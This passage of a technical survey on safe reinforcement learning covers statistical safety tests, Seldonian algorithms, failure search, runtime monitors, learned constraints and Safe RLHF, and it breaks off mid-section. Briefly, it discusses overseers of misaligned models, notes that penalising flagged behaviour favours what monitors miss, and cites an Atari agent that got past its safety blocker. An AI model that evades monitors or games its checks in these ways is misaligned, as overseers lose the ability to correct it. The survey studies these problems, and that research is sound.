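A test with 95% confidence can still pass a policy just over the safety limit 5% of the time, though it rarely passes much worse ones. If a developer tests 100 policies just over the limit, about five will pass. A developer who keeps training new policies until one passes has a better than even chance of accepting an unsafe one by the 14th such candidate.

The share of passing policies that are unsafe also depends on how many candidates are safe. If five safe policies are tested alongside the 100 unsafe ones and all five pass, about half of the policies that pass are unsafe. If none of the candidates are safe, every policy that passes is unsafe, even though the test has worked as designed.

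The standard remedy is to test each candidate more strictly. With 100 candidates, the developer can allow each one a 0.05% chance of passing wrongly, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of them below 5%. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 then takes about 7,600 clean episodes per candidate instead of 3,000. The developer has to count every candidate, including those discarded after failing.

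### Algorithms that can refuse to answer

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed building a safety test into the learning algorithm itself. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, $g$, which is above zero when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of error, $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ that learns from data $D$ must then satisfy

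$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and pass the safety test, and the other to calculate an upper bound on $g$ for that candidate. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the user can keep the existing policy or collect more data.

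The second part of the data has to be separate because the algorithm may compare thousands of policies before choosing one. The policy that looks safest on the first part probably looks that way partly by luck, and that luck is unlikely to repeat on data that had no influence on the choice.

A common bound, based on Student's t-test, is

$$\bar{z} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average over $m$ test results, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ is about 1.65 for 95% confidence in a large sample. Suppose the van's limit is 0.05 accidents per trip, and a candidate has accidents on 3% of its test trips. With 100 trips, the bound is 0.058, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 400 trips, it is 0.044, and the algorithm returns the candidate.

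This bound treats the average as normally distributed, which is a bad approximation when accidents are rare. If the test trips include no accidents, the standard deviation and the bound are both zero, even after only two trips. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume normality, but it would need about 3,700 trips to pass the candidate that the t-test passes with 400. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the same framework, says that strictly Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical and presents quasi-Seldonian ones as a compromise.

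Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set how much insulin to inject before a meal, and the undesirable behaviour was an increase in low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. Their algorithm used daily records of treatment under an existing policy. In 200 trials, it never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it could improve on the existing treatment with between one and five months of data. A similar algorithm without the safety test often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

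By the same $3/n$ rule, 200 clean trials are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%. The guarantee covers only the behaviour the user has defined, and it is relative to the existing treatment, so a new policy could be as dangerous as the old one. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and don't suggest giving the learned policies to patients.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) extends the approach to constrained Markov decision processes. Its method learns from recorded data and returns a policy that, with statistical guarantees, is at least as good as the old one on every objective. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety test to the training of language models. They make the constraint stricter during training than in the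 final test, because repeatedly evaluating a model on the same data makes it look more likely to pass than it is. They report that, in experiments with three small language models, the method produced safe models with high probability. However, the test measures harm with a learned cost model, so an unsafe language model could pass if the cost model is wrong.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify a policy it produces itself but can't regulate one that someone else's algorithm has trained. A developer could still run the safety test on such a policy, but failing the test wouldn't make the policy safer.

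### Searching for rare failures

Most random tests put the policy in situations it handles easily. Uesato and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict which starting conditions will lead to failure, and test the policy on those.

The predictor needs examples of failures, which the final policy rarely produces. Uesato and colleagues get them from training, when earlier versions of the policy failed more often. The predictor also receives the stage of training and the amount of random exploration, which helps it distinguish a difficult situation from a weak policy. It only has to rank situations correctly by risk of failure, even if its estimates of the failure rate are inaccurate.

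The method searches for a failure by drawing 10,000 starting poses for the humanoid, running the policy from the pose predicted to be most dangerous, and repeating with new poses until the robot falls. For a simulated racing car, it draws 1,000 track shapes at a time and searches for a collision with a wall.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
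| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Across five policies, the search needed a median of 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for the car and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Even with that time included, the search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

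A simpler method is to rerun the situations in which the policy failed during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found no failures for one policy, because that policy had learned to handle all of those situations, though it still fell in others.

A single failure shows that a policy can fail, but it doesn't show how often. Counting failures in the hardest situations would exaggerate the rate, so Uesato and colleagues correct for how often each situation would normally occur. Suppose sharp bends make up 1% of tracks, and a car crashes on one sharp bend in 100 and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000, so 10,000 random tests would produce one crash on average. If half of those tests use sharp bends instead, they produce about 50 crashes. Sharp bends are now 50 times as common as they normally are, so each crash counts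 as a fiftieth, and the estimated rate is still one in 10,000 on average. But an estimate based on 50 crashes is much more reliable than one based on a single crash.

The last two rows of the table show how many episodes it took to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. The improvement is 14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid, much smaller than for finding a single failure, because the tests have to cover every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find. If the predictor wrongly rates some dangerous situations as safe, the tests will rarely include them, and the estimate will usually be too low. Running random tests alongside limits this error and takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

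Better estimates also help developers choose between policies. Of the 50 humanoid policies, 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests could not rank them. With the predictor, Uesato and colleagues could select a policy that was more than three times as reliable.

Uesato and colleagues say that this approach is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like its earlier ones. The Road Runner agent found a new way to die late in training, and a predictor trained on its earlier deaths might well have missed it. The method also requires a tester who can choose the starting conditions, which is easy in a simulator but much harder on a public road.

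### Repairing a policy that fails

Once a search has found failures, the developer can try to remove them without training a new policy from scratch. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes a method that finds counterexamples, which are starting states from which the policy eventually reaches an unsafe state. The method then changes the policy to remove them and searches again.

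Some search programs, called verifiers, always find a counterexample if one exists. If the search uses a verifier and the repair finishes, the policy is safe from every starting state, which no number of random tests could prove. But the repair may never finish, because each change can introduce new failures. If the search program is not a verifier, it can miss counterexamples, so finding none does not prove that the policy is safe.

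To check whether a change to the policy has worked, one normally has to simulate whole episodes. Boetius and Leue reduce this work with a safety critic that judges starting states rather than filtering actions. Since the critic can be wrong, their method repairs both the critic and the policy. It first trains the critic to recognise the known counterexamples as unsafe, then changes the policy until the critic rates them as safe. If a simulation shows that some of them still lead to danger, it repeats both steps.

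The critic could forget old failures as it learns new ones. The policy could then return to its original behaviour, and the cycle would repeat. To prevent this, they suggest keeping the old unsafe trajectories in the critic's training data. Their paper leaves experiments to future work, so the method is only a proposal. It also assumes that actions have fully predictable effects.

Counterexamples are no longer useful as test cases once the policy has been changed to handle them. A policy changed to handle 500 particular situations should succeed in them, so its success there is little evidence of its failure rate elsewhere.

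### Warnings during an episode

A supervisor that can't certify a policy may still be able to detect an episode that is going wrong. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that does this using the agent's Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the future reward from each available action. The monitor doesn't need access to the environment or the inside of the network.

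The monitor groups states with similar Q-values. In a simple car task, this reduced 247,035 states to 13,171 groups. The monitor then records which groups the agent has visited so far in the episode. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, estimates the probability that the episode will end in a violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval goes above 50%.

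Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on 1,000 episodes of each of three tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole and must not leave its track. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks its way up a hill and must not cross the left border. In the third, a car must avoid collisions on a motorway.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average share of the episode left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
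| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 71% |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 77% |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 45% |

The first two results are very good, although 99 successes out of 99 are compatible with a miss rate of about 3%. The monitor did much worse on the motorway, where it missed nearly a third of the collisions. Its warnings there came only about three steps before the collision on average, and sometimes only one step before.

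The policies in these tests failed in 6% to 13% of episodes, so the monitors had many failures to learn from. The Cart-Pole monitor trained on 215 unsafe episodes. At the humanoid's failure rate, collecting that many failures would take about 24 million episodes. Monitors trained this way therefore work best for policies that fail often, which developers would probably not want to deploy.

### Limiting the policies in advance

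Another approach is to decide which policies are acceptable before the agent learns its task. *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space* (Westley and Rens, 2025) does this with a method called ViGIS. In the first phase, ViGIS identifies which actions are safe in each state. A policy belongs to the "safe policy space" if it uses only those actions. In the second phase, the agent learns its task with any standard algorithm but chooses only from the safe actions.

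For each action, ViGIS calculates how far the probability of breaking each constraint exceeds the tolerance for that constraint, then averages these excesses. The action is safe if the average is below a threshold. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 for entering a high-crime area and 0.5 for driving through a storm. If an action has a 0.3 chance of entering a high-crime area and a 0.4 chance of driving through a storm, the excesses are 0.2 and 0, so the average is 0.1.

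One version, ViGIS-P, calculates these probabilities from a known model. The other, ViGIS-L, learns them by trial and error, so it breaks the constraints many times in the first phase. Westley and Rens suggest running that phase in simulation.

In one test, a taxi crossed a grid with cliffs, crime, potholes and storms. It moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and slipped to one side otherwise. With no tolerance for danger, ViGIS-P averaged 0.71 violations per trial and ViGIS-L 0.20, compared with 1.51 for an earlier cautious method. An ordinary agent earned much more reward than all three. In a simpler game, where a robber had to avoid a guard and always moved as intended, neither version broke a constraint. On a version of Cart-Pole with a neural network, ViGIS-L reduced violations only from 7.92 to 5.65 per trial.

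All of ViGIS-P's violations in the taxi world happened in two squares where every move carried some risk. ViGIS-P checks only the next step, so it let the taxi drive into these dead ends. A shield would have kept the taxi out of them. When Westley and Rens made the taxi stop in a dead end, it had no violations, but a real taxi would then need someone to move it.

As with per-state constraints, small approved risks add up. If the threshold allows a 1% chance of an accident at every step, the chance of at least one accident in 100 steps can reach 63%.

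### Looking inside the network

Tests can reveal a failure only if they include a situation that triggers it. An overseer that could read the network might find a dangerous tendency before anything triggered it. Alignment Forum's *AI Oversight*, an encyclopedia entry from 2022, describes an overseer that has access to a model's internals and checks that the model isn't misaligned (roughly, pursuing goals its designers didn't intend), even if its behaviour in training looks fine.

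The entry lists a few techniques. A person or another AI system could examine the network with transparency tools. Testers could also look for inputs that trick a misaligned model into revealing that it is misaligned, which is similar to the failure search described above. The entry reports no experiments with these techniques, so it shows only that researchers have proposed them.

Ideally, the overseer would watch from the start of training and catch a bad tendency as soon as it appeared. Peter Barnett, whose post is the source of this entry's definition, argues in its title that this "seems hard". One difficulty is that a new network's weights are more or less arbitrary, so it has no goals to find. Goals would presumably form gradually, and the overseer would have to recognise a bad one while it was still incomplete. An overseer that starts later has more to examine, but the bad tendency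 may already be established.

Even a good overseer would sometimes be wrong, so it matters how the developer uses its verdicts. Training that penalises whatever the overseer finds also favours behaviour that it misses, as happened with the Road Runner blocker. Discarding each flagged model and training another avoids that direct pressure, but a developer who does this often enough will eventually get a misaligned model that passes.

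## How can a supervisor learn a constraint that nobody has written down?

A constrained Markov decision process needs a cost for every action in every state, and people often can't specify these costs. A passenger can tell that a taxi ride was dangerous but can't score each second of it. A complete formula for dangerous driving would need to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and the position of every other car. A program can instead learn the constraint from safety labels on whole trajectories, from demonstrations of safe behaviour, or from rules in ordinary language. In simulation, agents do nearly as well under a constraint learned from thousands of correct labels as under the true one, but much worse when the constraint is learned from a few dozen demonstrations.

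### Learning from a verdict on a whole trajectory

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, train a classifier to estimate the probability $p(s,a)$ that an action in a given state is safe. An evaluator, either a person or a program, looks at a segment of a trajectory and labels it unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The classifier's probability that the whole segment $\tau$ is safe is therefore a product over its steps:

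$$p(\tau) = \prod_{t} p(s_t,a_t).$$

If $y$ is 1 for a segment labelled safe and 0 for one labelled unsafe, the usual way to fit the classifier is to minimise the average of

$$-\big[\,y \log p(\tau) + (1-y)\log\big(1-p(\tau)\big)\,\big].$$

One label for 500 steps doesn't show which step was dangerous. This is the credit-assignment problem, and it can make the formula useless in practice. Even if the classifier gives every step a 99% chance of being safe, the product over 500 steps is only 0.7%. The classifier therefore predicts that nearly every long segment is unsafe, and it learns almost nothing from another "unsafe" label. Chirra and colleagues found that the classifier's updates either vanished or became enormous.

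Their remedy is to give every state the label of its segment and train the classifier on single states. In the formula, this replaces $1-\prod p$ with $\prod (1-p)$. The best estimate is then

$$p^*(s,a) = \frac{g(s,a)}{g(s,a)+b(s,a)},$$

where $g$ and $b$ measure how often the state and action appear in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this estimate is below a half, and 0 otherwise.

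Suppose a delivery van passes the depot gate on every trip, and the evaluator marks 60 trips out of 100 as unsafe. The estimate for the gate is 0.4, the share of trips marked safe, so the classifier wrongly treats the gate as dangerous. Shorter segments would fix this, because most segments containing the gate would then be safe, but they require more labels.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe. The learned cost can therefore be too high but not too low, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes that the labelled data include every state and action, so it doesn't cover a neural network's estimates for states and actions missing from the data.

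### Choosing which trajectories to label

Their algorithm, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), alternates between running the current policy, collecting labels, refitting the classifier and improving the policy with PPO-Lagrangian. To save labels, it shows the evaluator only trajectories with enough new states. It converts each state $s$ into a short code,

$$\phi(s) = \operatorname{sign}(As),$$

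where $A$ is a fixed table of random numbers. Similar states usually get the same code, and a state counts as new if its code doesn't yet appear in the labelled data. The number of queries falls as the agent runs out of new places to visit. In one comparison, this rule led to better results with about 1,950 queries than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000.

The rule partly settles when to call a human supervisor back. It fails if a dangerous state shares a code with familiar safe ones, because the evaluator may never see that state. Labelling also takes place between rounds of training, so the evaluator doesn't have to keep up with the agent but can't stop a dangerous action.

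Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. The table compares RLSF's average results, measured by the true cost, with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian with access to the true cost. For the first three tasks, the cost is the percentage of steps with a violation. For the last two, it is the total per episode, with a limit of 40.

| Task | Trajectories labelled | Labels per trajectory | Return, learned and known cost | True cost, learned and known cost |
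|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 890 | 1 | 36.4 and 45.3 | 1.9% and 0.4% |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 4,113 | 1 | 2,113 and 2,787 | 0.06% and 0.42% |
| Walker, speed limit | 4,170 | 1 | 2,783 and 2,947 | 0.05% and 0.16% |
| Point robot, goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 24.7 and 26.2 | 35.1 and 34.2 |
| Car robot, goal | 3,867 | 1,000 | 24.3 and 27.4 | 41.3 and 41.7 |

These are good results, but the goal tasks needed a label for every step. The robot touches small obstacles so briefly that one label for a long segment would do little to locate the danger. The Point robot needed about 7.9 million labels. At 0.8 seconds each, the time a person needed per frame in Pong, labelling them would take 73 days without a break. The driving scenarios also needed single-step labels, because an untrained driver was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe.

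A script supplied all the labels in these experiments by reading the true cost, and it never made a mistake. In Road Runner, by contrast, people made errors in the labels, and those errors helped the agent get past its blocker. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is noisier than their script's and recommend experiments with people.

### When the limit is unknown too

RLSF still requires the limit as an input, but *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) does not. Its evaluator labels a trajectory safe if the total cost is within some limit, and the algorithm receives neither the cost nor the limit.

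Many combinations of step costs and limit fit the same labels when a supervisor estimates both and predicts safety from the difference between the limit and the total cost. For example, if every trajectory has 1,000 steps, adding 0.01 to the cost of each step and 10 to the limit leaves every prediction unchanged.

TraCeS, their main method, instead estimates how the probability of safety changes during a trajectory. The score for step $t$ is

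$$m_t = \frac{P(\text{safe after step } t)}{P(\text{safe after step } t-1)}.$$

A step scores 0.5 if it halves the probability, say from 0.9 to 0.45, and 1 if it leaves it unchanged. The scores multiply to give the probability for the whole trajectory, so training needs only one label per trajectory. This is again a product over many steps, but here the factors come from a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. The training data also include segments of different lengths, which may help with the fitting problem that Chirra and colleagues found.

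The designer then chooses the share of trajectories that should be safe, 90% in the experiments. Leaving out discounting, the policy has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log m_t\Big] \ge \log 0.9.$$

In effect, $-\log m_t$ is a cost with a limit of 0.105, which an ordinary constrained algorithm can enforce. This constraint is stricter than a 90% target. If the model gives unsafe trajectories a 1% probability of safety and safe ones 100%, the constraint allows only 2.3% of trajectories to be unsafe.

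Low and Kumar used 12 simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25 and eight random seeds. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average true cost.

| Task | Cost and limit known | RLSF, limit known | Cost and limit estimated separately | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car robot, circle | 18.3, 23.5 | 14.3, 33.8 | 18.0, 28.2 | 17.4, 11.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,008, 2.1 | 2,469, 0.5 | 2,624, 99.7 | 2,373, 22.4 |
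| Hopper | 1,046, 29.1 | 1,578, 20.4 | 1,620, 284.2 | 1,611, 17.1 |
| Walker | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,798, 0.3 | 2,491, 16.7 | 2,211, 24.1 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. Estimating the cost and limit separately failed badly on several tasks, which is consistent with the concern that labels can't determine both. On eight of the tasks, TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories, fewer than RLSF on some and more on others. Before training, the researchers had also fitted the models to recorded trajectories labelled by a script, reaching about 95% accuracy. The labels recorded whether each trajectory exceeded 25, but the averages don't show how many did.

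The scores also differ from the true cost. Estimated safety usually dropped most just after the total passed the limit of 25, with smaller drops at other violations. The model had mostly learned to recognise the violation that broke the limit. A designer who later wanted a limit of 10 would therefore need new labels, whereas a separate cost function would still work.

### Safety that depends on history

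Some rules can't be written as a sum of costs for single states. Suppose a car may leave its safe zone for no more than 15% of any 20 consecutive steps, or three steps. A car that spends six steps outside obeys the rule if those steps are spread over a long drive, but breaks it if they are consecutive. Any fixed cost for being outside gives both drives the same total.

Researchers call such a rule non-Markovian, because the current state doesn't contain enough information to apply it. A shield can enforce one by adding a counter to the state, as with the robot on the hot plate, but the shield's designer has to know what to count.

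Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a recurrent network to learn the relevant history from labels. The network updates a summary $h_t$ at each step and estimates

$$P(\text{safe}) = \prod_t P(\text{safe at step } t \mid s_t, h_t, a_t).$$

The policy also receives the summary, so it can become more careful when the car has already spent three steps outside. For each task, the researchers collected about 400,000 trajectories from an agent that was learning without constraints. A script labelled them, and the network reached 97% to 99% accuracy.

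The researchers tested the method on nine control tasks. One limited a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps, and others used the safe-zone rule. They report that the agent learned safe policies with good rewards, though lower ones than an unconstrained agent earned. They aimed for 90% of trajectories to obey the rule throughout.

A version whose policy didn't receive the summary did worse on three of the tasks, including the walking robot. It still did reasonably well on most, possibly because the current state often gives clues about the past. For example, a robot that is moving fast was probably moving fast a moment ago.

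### Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints without labels, by finding those that would explain demonstrations from someone who knows how to do the task safely. For example, if a driver would get a reward of 10 for the short route and 6 for the long one, yet always takes the long one, a constraint probably forbids the short one.

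In one common model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}\prod_t \phi(s_t,a_t)$, where $r(\tau)$ is its return and $\phi$ is the estimated probability that each step is allowed. With no constraints, the driver would take the long route with probability $e^6/(e^6+e^{10})$, or 1.8%. If the short route is forbidden, that probability rises to 100%. Forty trips on the long route are therefore strong evidence of a constraint.

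The trips are poor evidence of which constraint the driver is following. The driver may be avoiding a weak bridge, a school, or any road with a speed limit above 50, and all three rules would produce the same trips. The model also tends to forbid too much. Suppose a third route is safe and has a reward of 2. If only the short route is forbidden, the long route has a probability of 98.2% on each trip, so the probability that all 40 trips take it is about 48%. Forbidding the third route as well raises this to 100%, although the driver avoided that route only because its reward is low.

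Researchers therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. Finding this set exactly is usually too slow, so many methods alternate between training a policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to penalise what the policy does but the expert doesn't. These methods assume that the expert pursues reward as well as safety. If a driver took a longer route for the scenery, the method would wrongly infer that the shorter route was unsafe.

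*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that avoids choosing between explanations. SafeQIL estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The agent's reward mixes the task reward, which dominates in familiar states, with a penalty of $-\log \phi(s)$, which dominates in unfamiliar ones. A state with a probability of 0.01 has a penalty of 4.6.

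The method also limits the agent's estimates of future reward. If the estimate for an unfamiliar state is higher than the estimate for the most similar demonstrated state, training lowers it. The agent is then less likely to seek large rewards in states the expert never visited, but it can still learn how to return to familiar ones.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a keyboard to control the robot. They compared SafeQIL with several other methods, including VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

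| Task | Human | No constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 11.4, 0 | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 |
| Point robot, circle | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 |
| Car robot, buttons | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 |
| Car robot, pushing | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent. But the human demonstrators caused no violations, and only VICRL on the circle task came close to that. On three of the four tasks, SafeQIL earned less than half the reward that the demonstrators did. Both methods did best on the circle task, which has the simplest constraint, a boundary. Neither method reliably learned from 40 demonstrations that touching particular objects was dangerous.

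### Constraints in ordinary language

Sometimes a person can state a rule in a sentence but not as a function of states and actions. Yang, Hu and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2021), trained a network to translate the sentence into a form the agent could use. They hired online workers to write more than 3,300 rules for a simulated grid world and a simulated robot in Safety Gym. Some rules limited how often the agent could enter a hazard, for example by letting it step on lava no more than five times. Others set a minimum distance from something, or applied only after an earlier event, such as a rule against walking on water after walking on grass.

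In the grid, the agent sees a square of 49 cells. The network, called the constraint interpreter, reads the sentence, marks which of those cells are forbidden, and outputs a number for the limit. For rules that depend on earlier events, it keeps a memory of the states visited. Yang and colleagues trained it on the movements of a random agent, with the true violations as labels. They then kept the interpreter unchanged while training a policy to earn reward within the limits it produced.

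This kind of interpreter still needs the true cost during its own training, but then nobody has to write a new cost function for each new sentence. The interpreter can also combine rules by adding up the marked cells, even if the policy has trained with only one rule at a time.

Later work relies on language models pretrained on large amounts of text. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) describe work by Lou and colleagues that uses such models to interpret rules people have written. Chua, Wang and Yao instead try to learn the constraints, together with the reward, from good and bad examples. One such constraint might be a network that scores how likely the next word is to make a reply toxic.

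Bad examples rule out some explanations that good ones leave open, but not all. In one illustration, the good reply names Paris as the capital of France, while the bad reply names Berlin and insults the user. From this pair alone, a program can't determine whether the fault is the wrong city, the insult or both. It would need a polite wrong answer and a rude correct one to separate them.

Chua and colleagues report fewer violations in a text-based navigation game when the danger zones moved, and no violations when they applied learned constraints to a small language model. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept, so it provides little evidence about open-ended conversation.

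### Do learned constraints transfer better than learned rewards?

Ray and colleagues conjectured that a learned cost would carry over to new tasks more easily than a learned reward. One could test this directly by learning both from the same kind of feedback, applying each to a new task and comparing the results.

Chirra and colleagues tested half of this. They learned a cost function with the Point robot, then used it without new labels to train Doggo, a four-legged robot. On the circle task, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 with a violation rate of 0.18% under the transferred cost function, and 2.69 with a rate of 0.63% under the true one. On the goal task, where the cost limit was 40, it earned 1.20 with a cost of 37.3 under the transferred function, and 1.45 with a cost of 40.9 under the true one. These differences are small for an experiment with three seeds, so the cost function transferred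 well.

The researchers had made this easier by hiding the robot's own speed and acceleration from the cost function, which left only the robot's readings of goals, boundaries and obstacles. Both robots also had the same tasks. A reward for reaching goals, learned from the same readings, might have transferred just as well.

Yang and colleagues changed the task instead of the robot. In the grid, collecting a key earned 3 points during training and lost 3 points in the test. The test used new sentences but the same kinds of rule and hazard. The agent kept its interpreter and adapted its policy to the new rewards without receiving cost signals. It had fewer violations and usually earned more than a single network that had learned to turn sentences and observations directly into actions.

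This is good evidence for keeping the constraint in a separate component, but the experiment compared it with a policy, not a learned reward. A learned reward would have failed here because the researchers reversed the value of the key and left the hazards as they were. Costs transfer better than rewards when goals change and dangers stay the same, but if a robot moves from a warehouse to a hospital, where it still delivers boxes but faces different dangers, the reward may be the part that transfers.

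The experiment by Chua and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They report that their method handled changed conditions better than standard training from human feedback, which uses a learned reward. However, their method also used different training data and updated the policy differently, so the improvement may not come from the learned constraints.

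## How are constraints imposed when a language model is fine-tuned?

Researchers have no formula for harm, so they train a second model to score how harmful an answer is, then limit the language model's average score during fine-tuning. In 2023 this approach reduced harmful answers on a set of test prompts from about half to 2.45%. Later methods add a statistical test, correct errors in the harm score, or keep the average within its limit throughout training. All of these methods depend on how well the learned score matches real harm, and a model can meet an average limit while giving some very harmful answers.

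### From text to rewards and costs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The answer is usually scored only after the last token, so many researchers treat the whole answer as a single action. One learned model scores the answer's helpfulness, which is the reward, and another scores its harm, which is the cost. Chua and colleagues also propose a separate cost for false statements.

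Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the language model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}},$$

so a lead of two points means that 88% of people would prefer A. Finally, an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model discourages it from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

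Labellers who give a single preference between two responses have to weigh helpfulness against harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Two labellers who agree on this may still prefer different responses.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates judgments of helpfulness from judgments of harmlessness. Labellers first mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. Labellers then rank pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

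The cost model learns from the rankings to give the more harmful answer a higher score, and from the safety marks to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. In effect, a score of $C$ means a probability of harm of $1/(1+e^{-C})$, so a score of 3 means 95% and a score of −3 means 5%.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They therefore limit the average:

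$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

The limit $d$ was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. To enforce it, they use a Lagrangian method with a slightly different update for the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big).$$

Updating the multiplier's logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero. With the step size of 0.04 used in the later rounds, an average cost two points over the limit raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.08, and an average cost two points under it lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.92. The algorithm weights the reward by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a multiplier of 3 puts three quarters of the weight on avoiding harm.

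In each round, the researchers collected new answers and labels, retrained the reward and cost models, and then fine-tuned the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the current model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and added the ones that worked to the training prompts.

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Human labellers judged 53.08% of its answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of fine-tuning. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means that people would prefer the new model's answer about 89% of the time.

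We can't attribute all of this improvement to the multiplier, because each round also added new data. A better test of the multiplier is a comparison with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, but its ratings mostly agreed with people's elsewhere in the paper.

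The experiments covered only single questions and answers with a model from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. Researchers have since changed most parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to prompts with images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) makes safety the objective and limits how much general ability the model loses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

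### Adding a safety test

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model really meets its limit. HC-RLHF, the method by Chittepu and colleagues that adds a Seldonian safety test, uses this stricter constraint during training:

$$\bar{C} + K s \le d.$$

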